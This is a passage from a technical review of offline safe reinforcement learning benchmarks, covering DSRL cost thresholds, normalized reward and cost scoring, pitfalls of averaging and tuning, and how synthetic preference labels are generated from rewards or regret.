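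| C: 0 in 95% of episodes, 500 in the rest | 25 | No | 95% | Yes | 95% |

Policy A passes DSRL's test although half its episodes exceed the limit. Policy C fails that test because of rare episodes with very high costs, which the probabilistic version allows as long as they stay rare. None of the three policies meets the zero-violation standard. C comes closest, while B passes both other tests but has at least one violation in every episode.

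A policy can be worse than policy A and still pass. If its cost is 21 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its average is 18.9, which is under the limit of 20 even though 90% of episodes exceed it. Markov's inequality states that P(C(τ) ≥ a) ≤ E[C(τ)] / a for any cost that is never negative. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 10% of episodes exceed 20, the average must be no more than 2, a tenth of the limit.

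When the limit is very small, the expected and probabilistic versions are nearly the same. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Gather task, which DSRL doesn't include, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Gronauer sets the task's limit at 0.2. If each bomb touched adds a cost of 1, keeping the average cost per episode within that limit means the robot may touch a bomb in at most one episode in five.

*Saute RL* (2022) aims for a stricter version of the budget, in which the policy is "almost surely" safe: the total stays within κ with probability 1. Policy A would fail this requirement. It still differs from zero violation because a robot may stay in the unsafe area until its budget runs out. MASA has separate constraint types for the expected and probabilistic versions, so an experimenter has to choose one explicitly.

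The choice matters for synthetic labels because each label applies to a single trajectory, not to a policy's average. Labeling policy A's trajectories with κ = 20 marks half of them unsafe, even though the policy passes the final test. The learner then trains on a per-episode definition of safety but is evaluated on an average. Labeling segments requires a further step, because κ applies to a whole episode and a segment covers only part of one.

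### Where DSRL's thresholds come from

Liu and colleagues use thresholds of 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. They list these values among their algorithm settings without giving a reason for them. They use three thresholds because earlier studies mostly tested only one, and they wanted to see whether an algorithm could adapt to different ones. The thresholds are conventions for comparing algorithms and aren't based on measurements of how many steps a robot could tolerate inside a virtual hazard.

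The next table shows how much the thresholds allow, assuming that each violating step costs 1.

| Task | Steps per episode | Thresholds | Share of steps that may violate | Highest recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 | 2–8% | 120 |
| PointCircle1 | 500 | 20, 40, 80 | 4–16% | 200 |
| BallRun | 100 | 10, 20, 40 | 10–40% | 80 |
| CarRun | 200 | 10, 20, 40 | 5–20% | 40 |
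| MetaDrive, medium roads | up to 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 | 1–4% | 50 |

At the top threshold, a BallRun trajectory can violate the safety constraints in 40 of its 100 steps and still count as safe. In CarRun, the top threshold equals the highest recorded cost, so every trajectory in the dataset is safe. BC-Safe then trains on the same data as BC-All, and every trajectory label computed at this threshold is +1.

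Other researchers use different limits. Ji and colleagues used 25 for the CarGoal1 results given at the start. Gronauer also used 25 for all the Run and Circle tasks, but with episodes of 250 to 1,000 steps, much longer than in DSRL's versions. *Safe CoR* (2024) sets limits of 0.025 for a goal task and 0.02 for a button task. If these are averages per step, 0.025 is equivalent to a limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

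Keswani and colleagues test on DSRL's tasks with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. On CarGoal1, their behaviour-cloning baseline had an average cost of 15.4, which exceeds their limit but is within all of DSRL's own thresholds. A claim that a policy is safe on DSRL therefore means little unless the paper also gives the cost limit κ.

### The case for a budget

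Despite these problems, a budget is useful because it gives every method the same limit, so researchers can compare algorithms by the reward each earns within it. Researchers can also adjust the budget by changing κ, which is simpler than redesigning the task. For example, a warehouse operator might accept more minor violations than a hospital would.

A budget is also more likely to be achievable than a zero-violation rule. If one random layout in a hundred starts a car too close to a hazard to stop in time, no policy can avoid violations in every episode, and even the best policy would fail a zero-violation rule. A limit of 20 on the average cost would still separate careful policies from careless ones.

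*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a recent paper, trains a policy that receives its remaining cost budget as an input at each step. Few recorded trajectories have a total cost close to κ, so a policy that starts with a budget of κ would have few examples to imitate. The method drops all trajectories over the limit and adds κ − C(τ) to the budget in each of the others. With κ = 20, a trajectory with a cost of 5 then starts with a budget of 20 and ends with 15 left. This lets the policy learn from cautious trajectories as well as those near the limit. It stayed within the limits on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks.

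Under this definition, κ is a ceiling, and reward ranks the policies below it. That makes sense for harm that builds up gradually, such as motor wear or time spent in a noisy area. It makes much less sense for collisions, since an allowance of 20 crashes per episode is hard to defend in any real application.

### The case for a hard limit

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) argues that limits on expected cost are not enough where even one violation is unacceptable. The alternative is to require safety in every state. This is harder than checking whether the current step has a cost, because a crash can become unavoidable before a car reaches the hazard. A car moving at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall and cannot steer round it, its cost is still 0 but a crash is certain.

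Reachability methods estimate which states are past this point. Keswani and colleagues define a function h(s) that is −1 in states without a cost and 25 in states with one. The value of a state is

V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over future steps t of h(sₜ) ]

The maximum selects the worst future moment, and the minimum assumes the best possible driving. If V(s) ≤ 0, the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid violations from s onwards. The method trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce the violation in infeasible ones, so no state requires a trade-off between the two.

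The maximum loses different information from the sum, namely the number of violating steps. A future has a value of 25 whether it contains one violating step or a hundred, so once a violation is unavoidable, this measure does not favour a short one. It also does not reflect how severe a violation is, because h is 25 for any cost above zero.

Barrier functions take a similar approach. Tayal and colleagues learn a function B that is at least 0 in safe states and negative elsewhere. They start from a function ℓ that is negative in failure states, and apply the rule

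B(xₜ) = min{ ℓ(xₜ), max over actions of B(xₜ₊₁) }

A state is thus only as safe as the best state the robot can reach from it. In the braking example, ℓ is positive 8 metres from the wall, but B is negative because every action leads towards a crash. A function with the same negative value everywhere would also satisfy this rule and make every state unsafe, so the method mixes in a little of ℓ at each update to prevent this. When the robot runs, a filter changes the action proposed by an ordinary policy as little as possible to keep the robot in the safe region. The guarantee for this approach is proven only in an idealised setting without learning errors, and a barrier learned from limited recordings will have some.

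A third approach is lexicographic ordering, in which a goal matters only when the options are equal on every higher-ranked goal. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy to reduce cost and then to increase reward. Its version for several costs can prioritize avoiding collisions over obeying traffic rules, and both over comfort, which restores some of the information about severity that is lost when costs are summed. However, this requires a separate cost for each, and DSRL stores only one.

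The ordering is also less strict than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues count a policy as feasible if its expected cost is at most κ, and choose the feasible policy with the most reward. With κ = 20, they would prefer a policy with a cost of 19 to one with a cost of 0 and slightly less reward. The threshold κ is still a budget, although training reduces cost first.

DSRL's usual test isn't designed to show whether a hard limit holds. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cost per episode, not safety in every state. An average of exactly 0 does show that no test episode had a violation, because costs are never negative. Their method's normalized cost (average cost divided by κ) rounds to 0.00 on 10 of 26 tasks, which allows at most one or two violating steps in 60 episodes. On CarGoal1, the method passed their limit of 10 while averaging 8 violating steps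 per episode.

Avoiding violations sometimes greatly reduces reward. On SwimmerVelocity, their method had no violations and a normalized reward of 0.13, while another method reached 0.62 and also stayed within the limit. But on HopperVelocity, their method again had no violations and earned the highest reward of all eight methods, so a budget for that task would permit violations that aren't necessary for good performance.

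### Two signals or one penalty

Subtracting a penalty from the reward removes the need to choose a limit, and some environments are built this way. In a driving environment from Emerge Lab, reaching a goal adds 1.0 to the reward by default, a collision subtracts 0.5 and leaving the road subtracts 0.2. One goal offsets two collisions, so a car that reaches three goals and hits two other cars scores 2.0, twice as much as a car that reaches one goal safely.

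Penalties have an advantage over DSRL's costs because they can give a collision more weight than a wheel off the road. ALF, a reinforcement learning library, adds a penalty of 20 for hitting a vehicle in MetaDrive, since the simulator's own penalty is the same for every kind of crash. A separate cost function could also use unequal weights, such as 20 for a collision and 1 for each step over the speed limit, with a limit on the total.

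Algorithms often combine the two signals internally even when the definition of safety keeps them apart. The second stage of LexiSafe uses an adjustable penalty like PPO-Lag's, with a weight λ that changes during training:

λ ← max{0, λ + ν(C(τ) − κ)}

The designer chooses the cost limit κ, and the algorithm searches for the weight λ by adjusting it in steps scaled by ν. With κ = 20 and ν = 0.01, a trajectory with a cost of 50 raises λ by 0.3, and one with a cost of 10 lowers it by 0.1.

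Separate signals are especially important for synthetic feedback, where one set of labels is supposed to describe reward and the other safety. MetaDrive doesn't fully separate them. With its default settings, hitting a vehicle replaces that step's reward with −5, compared with 10 for arriving at the destination. Preferences computed from such rewards contain some information about safety, so a learner could avoid some crashes without any safety labels. This effect is probably small on DSRL's easy roads, where Seo and colleagues found that unsafe trajectories mostly had high rewards. An experimenter should still check the reward code before attributing a safe policy to the safety labels.

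## Scoring a policy for reward and safety

To score a finished policy, an experimenter runs it in the simulator and adds up the true reward and cost of each episode. A reward of 15 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, and a cost of 30 is within a limit of 40 but over a limit of 20, so DSRL rescales both totals before comparing methods.

### The two formulas

Liu and colleagues define the scores of a policy π as

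normalized reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalized cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

R_π and C_π are the policy's total reward and cost per episode, averaged over the test episodes. r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task. If these are 0 and 40, a policy with an R_π of 16 has a normalized reward of 0.4. If its C_π is 15 and κ is 20, its normalized cost is 0.75.

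The constant ε prevents division by zero when κ = 0, and is 0 for any other threshold. With κ = 0 the formula becomes 1 + C_π/ε, so any violation gives a score above 1. The size of that score is arbitrary because it depends on ε. For example, an average cost of 0.5 gives 6 with ε = 0.1 and 1.5 with ε = 1. The 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues instead always adds ε, and it multiplies the reward by 100.

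r_min and r_max are fixed for each task, so filtering its dataset doesn't change them. Keswani and colleagues instead take them from the dataset, which makes no difference with the full data but could with a filtered version. If a task's rewards ranged from 0 to 40 and a filter removed every trajectory with a reward above 30, a policy earning 24 would score 0.6 by the task's range and 0.8 by the filtered dataset's.

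A normalized reward can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. BCQ-Lag scored 1.05 on HalfCheetahVelocity, slightly above the best recorded trajectory, and BEAR-Lag scored −1.01 on AntVelocity, far below the worst. A score of 1 is often the wrong target because the best recorded trajectory may be unsafe. If no safe policy can earn more than 60% of the range on a task, 0.6 is the highest score a safe policy can get, but readers can't tell this from the normalized reward alone.

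### DSRL's protocol

A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, so they compare rewards only among safe policies. By this rule, a policy with a cost of 0.99 and a reward of 0.2 beats one with a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 0.9.

Each algorithm runs on every task with three thresholds, three random seeds and 20 episodes for each combination, which makes 180 episodes per task. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, so different seeds give different policies from the same data. The published score is the average over all 180 episodes, using the final policy from each training run even if an earlier version was better.

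Using three thresholds takes a lot of computation because most algorithms have to be trained again for each one. These algorithms need nine training runs per task and 342 for the whole suite. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes the target cost as an input, so one trained policy can serve all three thresholds.

### The baselines of 2023

The table shows Liu and colleagues' average results as reward / cost. The last column shows the number of tasks with a normalized cost of at most 1.

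| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
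| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

BC-Safe was safe on far more tasks than any other method, although it is the simplest one here apart from BC-All. CDT earned considerably more reward but slightly exceeded the cost limit on two of the three suites. The other four methods, which all estimate values or corrections to the data, had average costs between two and four times the limit on Safety-Gymnasium.

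Those methods were also erratic. BEAR-Lag had 6.58 times the permitted cost on HalfCheetahVelocity, but on AntVelocity, a very similar task, it had no cost and earned less reward than any recorded trajectory. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, like PPO-Lag, use a cost penalty with an adjustable weight. PPO-Lag can measure the cost of its current policy by running it, but an offline method has to rely on a cost critic's estimate, which helps to explain the erratic results.

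Suppose κ is 20 and the critic keeps estimating a cost of 18 for a policy whose true cost is 60. The weight on cost falls to zero, and training then maximises reward alone, which leaves the policy unsafe. Now suppose the critic keeps estimating 22, only 4 higher, for a policy that never violates the constraint. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.02 per update, or 20 in a thousand updates, until reward hardly affects training and the policy becomes overly conservative.

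CDT has no such weight. Instead, the user requests a particular total reward and total cost, and CDT imitates what the recorded policies did when they achieved those totals. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound on how far the achieved totals can be from the requested ones. The bound gets looser as trajectories with the requested totals get rarer in the data. Requests for high reward and low cost are therefore least reliable on tasks where safe, successful trajectories are scarce.

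### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, report results for all 38 tasks using DSRL's thresholds, three seeds and 20 episodes. They compare their method, BCRL, with CDT and three methods from 2025. All these methods learn from the true rewards and costs.

BCRL gives the policy a cost budget as an extra input instead of using an adjustable weight. It first trains a cost critic, which ignores reward and estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. When it then trains the policy, it pairs each recorded action only with budgets at least as large as that lowest cost, so the policy learns which actions fit within a given budget.

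BCRL adjusts the cost budget when random events change the lowest expected future cost. If the budget is 20 and the lowest expected future cost is 15, the margin is 5. If a random event then raises the lowest expected cost to 18, BCRL keeps the margin at 5 by setting the budget to 23 (ignoring discounting). Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this keeps the average cost within κ if the critic is exact, though the cost of a single episode can still exceed κ.

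| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (2023) | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| CAPS (2025) | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 34 |
| CCAC (2025) | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 | 22 |
| LSPC (2025) | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 | 20 |
| BCRL (2026) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 38 |

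BCRL is safe on every task by DSRL's standard, which none of the 2023 baselines came close to achieving. Its reward gains over BC-Safe, which imitates the safe trajectories, are much less even. BCRL earns 0.69 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe, but only 0.38 on Safety-Gymnasium, compared with 0.34. Imitating the safe trajectories therefore remains competitive on most of the suite's navigation tasks.

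It's hard to say how much reward is left to gain because nobody knows the best safe policy for these tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate it for a small grid world whose rules they knew exactly. BCRL stayed within the cost limit there and lost only a little reward, and the loss shrank as they made the agent's movements less random.

Other recent results use the same datasets and formulas but can't go into this table because they score each task at a single cost limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of 10 for every task. Keswani and colleagues use one limit per suite, with three training runs of 20 episodes each. A car with an average cost of 16 on CarGoal1 would have a normalized cost of 1.6 at a limit of 10. At DSRL's limits of 20, 40 and 80, the same car would score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.47.

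### Averaging over thresholds

DSRL's average can hide a failure at the strictest threshold. Gong and colleagues report DroneCircle results at each threshold for PreSA, their method for learning from preferences and safety labels. Multiplying each normalized cost by its threshold, κ, gives the raw cost.

| κ | Normalized reward | Normalized cost | Raw cost per episode | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
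| 10 | 0.53 | 1.34 | 13.4 | No |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 11.0 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.72 | 12.0 | Yes |

DroneCircle counts as a safe task in the overall results because its average is 0.72, even though PreSA exceeded the strictest limit by a third. The raw costs also show that the drone flew in much the same way at every threshold, so it scored as safer mainly because the limit rose. The labels probably explain why its behavior changed so little. Of 20,000 segments, 4,625 were labeled safe at κ = 10 and 5,739 at κ = 40, so quadrupling the threshold changed fewer than 6% of the labels.

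A simple calculation shows what a policy can get away with if it ignores the threshold altogether. If its raw cost is always C, its average score at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40 is

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 = C / 17.1

A policy with the same cost at all three thresholds passes with any cost up to 17.1, which is 71% above the strictest limit. On Safety-Gymnasium, where the thresholds are twice as high, it passes with a cost of up to 34.3. DSRL introduced the three thresholds to test whether algorithms adapt, but the average can't show whether PreSA adapted on DroneCircle, because a drone with a constant cost of 12 would score 0.70, almost the same as PreSA. The separate results for each threshold can show this. PreSA did adapt on DroneRun, where its raw cost rose from 4.5 at κ = 10 to 11.6 at κ = 40.

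The average gives more weight to strict limits, since one extra violation adds four times as much to the score at κ = 10 as at κ = 40. But a policy with no violations at the two higher thresholds could have three times the permitted cost at the lowest one and still average exactly 1.

Normalized costs just under 1 are especially suspect. BCRL averages 0.99 on SwimmerVelocity across three cost thresholds. If it never exceeded 1, all three results must lie between 0.97 and 1. That would require very precise control of the cost, so BCRL more likely broke at least one of the limits. Its normalized costs on six other tasks lie between 0.90 and 0.98.

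### Averaging over tasks

When costs are averaged over a suite, very safe tasks can offset dangerous ones. BC-Safe's average cost on MetaDrive is 0.58 times the limit, but its cost is 3.25 times the limit on the hardsparse road and no more than 0.40 on any other. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, CAPS averages 0.86 despite a cost of 2.91 on DroneRun, and PreSA averages 0.81 despite a cost of 3.78 on AntCircle. Seo and colleagues' method has an average cost under the limit on all three suites but exceeds the limit on seven tasks.

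The average also depends on the mix of tasks. CDT's average of 1.06 on Safety-Gymnasium is just over the safety limit, but it averages 0.41 on the five velocity tasks and 1.26 on the sixteen navigation tasks, twelve of which it fails. A suite with more velocity tasks and fewer navigation tasks would have made CDT look safe.

A suite's average reward has a related problem, because it includes the reward of unsafe policies, while DSRL's rule compares reward only among safe ones. In the table of recent methods, LSPC has the highest average reward on MetaDrive, 0.74, but it exceeded the limit on seven of the nine roads.

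Counting safe tasks prevents a good result on one task from cancelling a bad one on another. However, it treats costs of 1.01 and 18 as the same failure, and it favors policies that do nothing. CPQ and CCAC are both safe on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but their average reward is −0.06, which is less than the worst recorded driver earned.

Brahmanage and Kumar found the same problem outside DSRL. They trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. The recorded captains had a close-encounter rate of 30%. CCAC would rank first on close encounters alone, because it reduced the rate to 11%, but its ships never reached their destination. BCRL reduced the rate only to 26%, but its ships reached their destination 88% of the time.

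One remedy is to count the tasks on which a method is safe and has the highest reward of any safe method. BCRL does this on 16 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues' method does it on 19, but it was tested against different methods, so the two counts aren't comparable.

### Tuning with a simulator

Every algorithm has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a safety penalty. Liu and colleagues chose them by running trained policies in the simulator. They first adjusted the basic settings with no cost limit until the agents could do the task. They then set the limit to 40 and searched over the safety settings, followed by the settings specific to each algorithm.

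They say that they wanted to find out what the algorithms were capable of, and that tuning without a simulator is an unsolved problem. Tuning with a simulator is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show what a hospital or carmaker with only recorded data could achieve, because offline learning is supposed to avoid testing twenty candidate policies on patients or on the road. The choice of 40 may also have favoured lenient limits, since it is the highest threshold for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive.

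The settings can decide whether a policy is safe. PreSA has a parameter δ for how confidently the policy must tell safe segments from unsafe ones. Gong and colleagues tried five values on DroneCircle:

| δ | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reward | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Normalized cost | 2.21 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 0.72 |

Only the last value, the one used for the main results on this suite, gives a safe policy. An offline user could guess that a stricter δ is safer, but could not tell whether 0.85 was strict enough.

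Choosing between versions of an algorithm raises the same difficulty. BCRL has one version for tasks with random events and one for deterministic tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar use the first on Bullet-Safety-Gym, where it earns an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the second. Liu and colleagues call those tasks largely deterministic, so anyone relying on their description would have chosen the lower-scoring version. Both versions are safe on all eight tasks, so the choice here affects only reward.

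Picking the best of many results also introduces a statistical bias. Suppose twenty settings all produce policies with a true normalized cost of 1.1, and each test has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the twenty measurements will typically be about 0.73, so the selected policy appears safe even though none of them is. The same bias arises when researchers save many versions of a policy during training and publish the best. Running the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this bias from the measurement, but the researchers have still used the simulator to choose the policy.

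Researchers can imitate a real offline user by tuning settings on a few tasks and keeping them fixed for the others. Liu and colleagues partly did this with CDT, using one set of settings for all 38 tasks.

### How much scores vary

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reran CDT with the original code and recommended settings. Its results reverse the verdict on four of the nine navigation tasks compared here.

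| Task | Cost in the DSRL paper | Cost in the rerun | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | Safe in both |
| PointCircle2 | 1.05 | 0.85 | Unsafe, then safe |
| PointGoal1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | Unsafe, then safe |
| PointGoal2 | 1.34 | 2.01 | Unsafe in both |
| PointPush1 | 0.48 | 1.11 | Safe, then unsafe |
| PointPush2 | 0.65 | 1.69 | Safe, then unsafe |
| CarCircle1 | 1.73 | 1.78 | Unsafe in both |
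| CarCircle2 | 2.53 | 3.45 | Unsafe in both |
| CarGoal1 | 1.21 | 1.01 | Unsafe in both |

Brahmanage and Kumar use the original CDT figures in their comparison. On PointPush2, a new method with a cost of 0.9 would therefore look worse than CDT in one paper and much better in the other. The new method in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a cost of 0.99 on three of these nine tasks, and differences as large as those in the table could easily push that cost over the limit.

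PreSA shows similar instability on BallRun. Gong and colleagues set a parameter α to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and got normalized costs of 0.09, 0.10, 2.80 and 0.12. A single bad training run is a more plausible explanation for the spike than 0.6 being a uniquely dangerous value, since with three seeds one run makes up a third of the evidence.

The spreads printed after the "±" sign are a poor guide to this uncertainty. They can't all be standard deviations over all 180 episodes, as Liu and colleagues describe them. BC-All doesn't use the threshold, so dividing the same cost by 20, 40 and 80 should produce a standard deviation of at least half the mean, but its PointGoal1 entry in the table is 0.95 ± 0.07. Some of the spreads may instead show the variation between seeds after averaging everything else.

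Spreads can also be very large. BCRL's cost on PointButton1 is 0.79 ± 2.10. If this spread does describe 180 separate episodes, the standard error is 2.10/√180, or about 0.16, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 1.10, so the policy's true mean cost could exceed the limit. Even this interval is too narrow, because the episodes come from only a few training runs and are not independent.

Treating each training run as one observation reflects the uncertainty more accurately. Suppose three seeds give normalized costs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.8, but the usual 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.30. With five seeds and the same mean and spread, it would run from 0.55 to 1.05. The two additional seeds would halve the width of the interval in this example, but they would not establish that the method is safe, because the interval would still include costs above 1.

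### What to report

*Certified Safety Curation* reports its results more informatively than most papers. It gives the raw reward and raw cost for each of its fifteen tasks and states the budget (20 or 25). Readers can also compare the raw costs with any other threshold, which an average of normalized costs doesn't allow. For its main methods, the paper adds 95% intervals from five seeds, calculated by bootstrapping (resampling the results many times to see how much their average changes). Five values are few for this technique, and the BC-All baseline has only one training run, tested on 100 episodes.

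The most useful addition to a study of synthetic safety labels is a separate table row for each threshold, κ. Changing κ changes the labels, so comparing raw costs across the rows shows whether the policy responded. If the costs stay the same, as on DroneCircle, either the labels barely changed or the change had little effect on the learner. Researchers should also report how they chose the settings and how many policies they ran in the simulator to choose them.

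The share of episodes with cost above κ and the share with any violation can both be calculated from the episode costs the simulator already records. Together they distinguish a policy that commits about 12 violations in every episode from one that commits 100 in one episode out of eight, though both have about the same average. These shares are less certain when there are few episodes. DSRL's protocol gives 60 episodes per threshold, and if none of them exceeds κ, the true rate could still be about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 episodes, with none above κ.

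## Generating preference labels from recorded rewards

Most scripts that generate preference labels from recorded rewards compare two segments by adding up the rewards in each and labeling the one with the larger sum as preferred, but the agent may have made worse decisions in that segment.

### From trajectories to labelled pairs

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a length k and cut segments of k consecutive steps from the trajectories. A CarGoal1 trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 937 overlapping segments of 64 steps, so experimenters draw a random sample.
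2. Put the segments into pairs.
3. Give each segment a score, such as the sum of its rewards.
4. Prefer the segment with the higher score, or draw the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

The segment length k determines which consequences of an action can affect its label. Suppose a car faces away from its goal and needs 20 steps to turn around. An 8-step segment would show only the turning, which earns nothing, while a 64-step segment would also include the drive that the turn made possible. But a long segment mixes good and bad decisions under a single label, so the learner needs more labels to tell them apart.

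Gong and colleagues trained PreSA on Bullet-Safety-Gym with segments of 32, 64 and 128 steps. BallRun has no result for 128 because its episodes last only 100 steps. On the other seven tasks, the average normalized cost was 1.05, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively, and the average normalized reward fell from 0.48 to 0.43. Segment length also affects the safety labels, so these figures don't isolate its effect on the preferences.

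Performance also depends on how segments are paired. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL, the method from which PreSA takes its preference training. CPL was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks with two kinds of dataset. The "sparse" kind had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs, so each segment appeared once. The "dense" kind had only 2,500 segments, but each was compared with every other, giving about 3.1 million pairs. CPL did better with the dense data, although those data covered fewer states and actions.

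A script can generate dense preference labels with very little computation. A person who took twenty seconds per pair would need more than 17,000 hours to label the same pairs, although sorting the segments would take far fewer comparisons. Results with dense synthetic labels are therefore a poor guide to what the same number of human-labelled segments could achieve.

An experimenter can also filter the pairs, for example by discarding those with nearly equal scores. This removes the pairs a human would be most likely to mislabel, but it makes the dataset easier than a human-labeled one.

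### Hard labels and random draws

A hard label always favors the segment with the higher reward, however small the difference, so a reward of 12.01 beats 12.00 just as it beats 0. Exact ties need a separate rule, because a script that prefers the first segment whenever its reward is at least as high as the second's will give every tie to the first. Ties are rare when the reward changes at every step but very common when the only reward is for reaching the goal. An experimenter can drop tied pairs or record "no preference", which counts as half a vote for each segment.

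When labels are drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, segments with close scores get mixed labels. If the scores are 12 and 11, the first segment wins 73% of the time. Because the probability depends on the scale of the scores, tasks with small rewards get noisier labels. If segment scores differ by at most 0.5, the better segment wins at most 62% of the time. Experimenters therefore need to divide the scores by a constant suited to each task.

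The learner infers how large a difference is from the proportion of labels favoring each option. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and three actions, where the data compare only the first two. If the first action wins c₁ times and the second c₂ times, the best fit makes their scores differ by ln(c₁/c₂). With 73 wins against 27, that is about 1, which matches the true difference in the example above. If the first action always wins, no finite difference fits best, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

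The same example shows a weakness of all preference labels. If the first two actions win equally often, a policy that chooses each half the time fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that chooses each of them 10% of the time and the third, unseen action 80% of the time. CPL therefore needs an extra term in its objective that favours the recorded actions.

Storing the Bradley-Terry probability itself, instead of a label drawn from it, would defeat the purpose of hiding the rewards, because a learner could calculate the exact difference in score from a probability such as 0.73.

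### Reward earned or decisions made

The usual score, partial return, counts only the rewards within a segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones.

Regret needs three quantities. V*(s) is the value of state s, meaning the total reward that an optimal policy would earn from there on average. Q*(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a and the optimal policy takes over afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

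A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages, so it is 0 if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, taking action aₜ in state sₜ earns the reward rₜ and leads to sₜ₊₁, so

Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)

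A*(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

Adding this up over a segment cancels all the values in between. With three steps, for example, the value terms are V*(s₁) − V*(s₀) + V*(s₂) − V*(s₁) + V*(s₃) − V*(s₂), which leaves V*(s₃) − V*(s₀). For a segment of k steps:

summed optimal advantage = summed reward + V*(sₖ) − V*(s₀)

Partial return is therefore only one of three terms. It leaves out how good the situation was at the start and end of the segment. The table shows two invented segments for which including those terms changes the label.

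| Segment | Summed reward | Value at the start | Value at the end | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 40 | 5 + 40 − 50 = −5 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 37 | 3 + 37 − 40 = 0 |

Segment A earned 5 points but used up 10 points of future reward, so its decisions lost 5 points. Segment B earned exactly what it used up, so all its decisions were optimal. A has the higher partial return but also the higher regret. If preference labels are drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, A would win 88% of the time under partial return and less than 1% of the time under regret.

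The two rules agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start values are then equal and the end values are zero. An experimenter can therefore reduce the disagreement by comparing whole episodes from the same starting state. This is difficult on DSRL's Goal, Button and Push tasks because their layouts are random.

When transitions are random, the choice of formula can also affect the labels. If the goal in CarGoal1 happens to reappear right in front of the car after an arrival, the value of the state jumps through luck. The general form of regret excludes this luck because Q* averages over all possible outcomes of an action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the formula with the start and end values as a separate rule, called the change in expected return. This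 change equals the summed advantage when transitions are deterministic, but otherwise good luck increases it.

### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two segments of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape.

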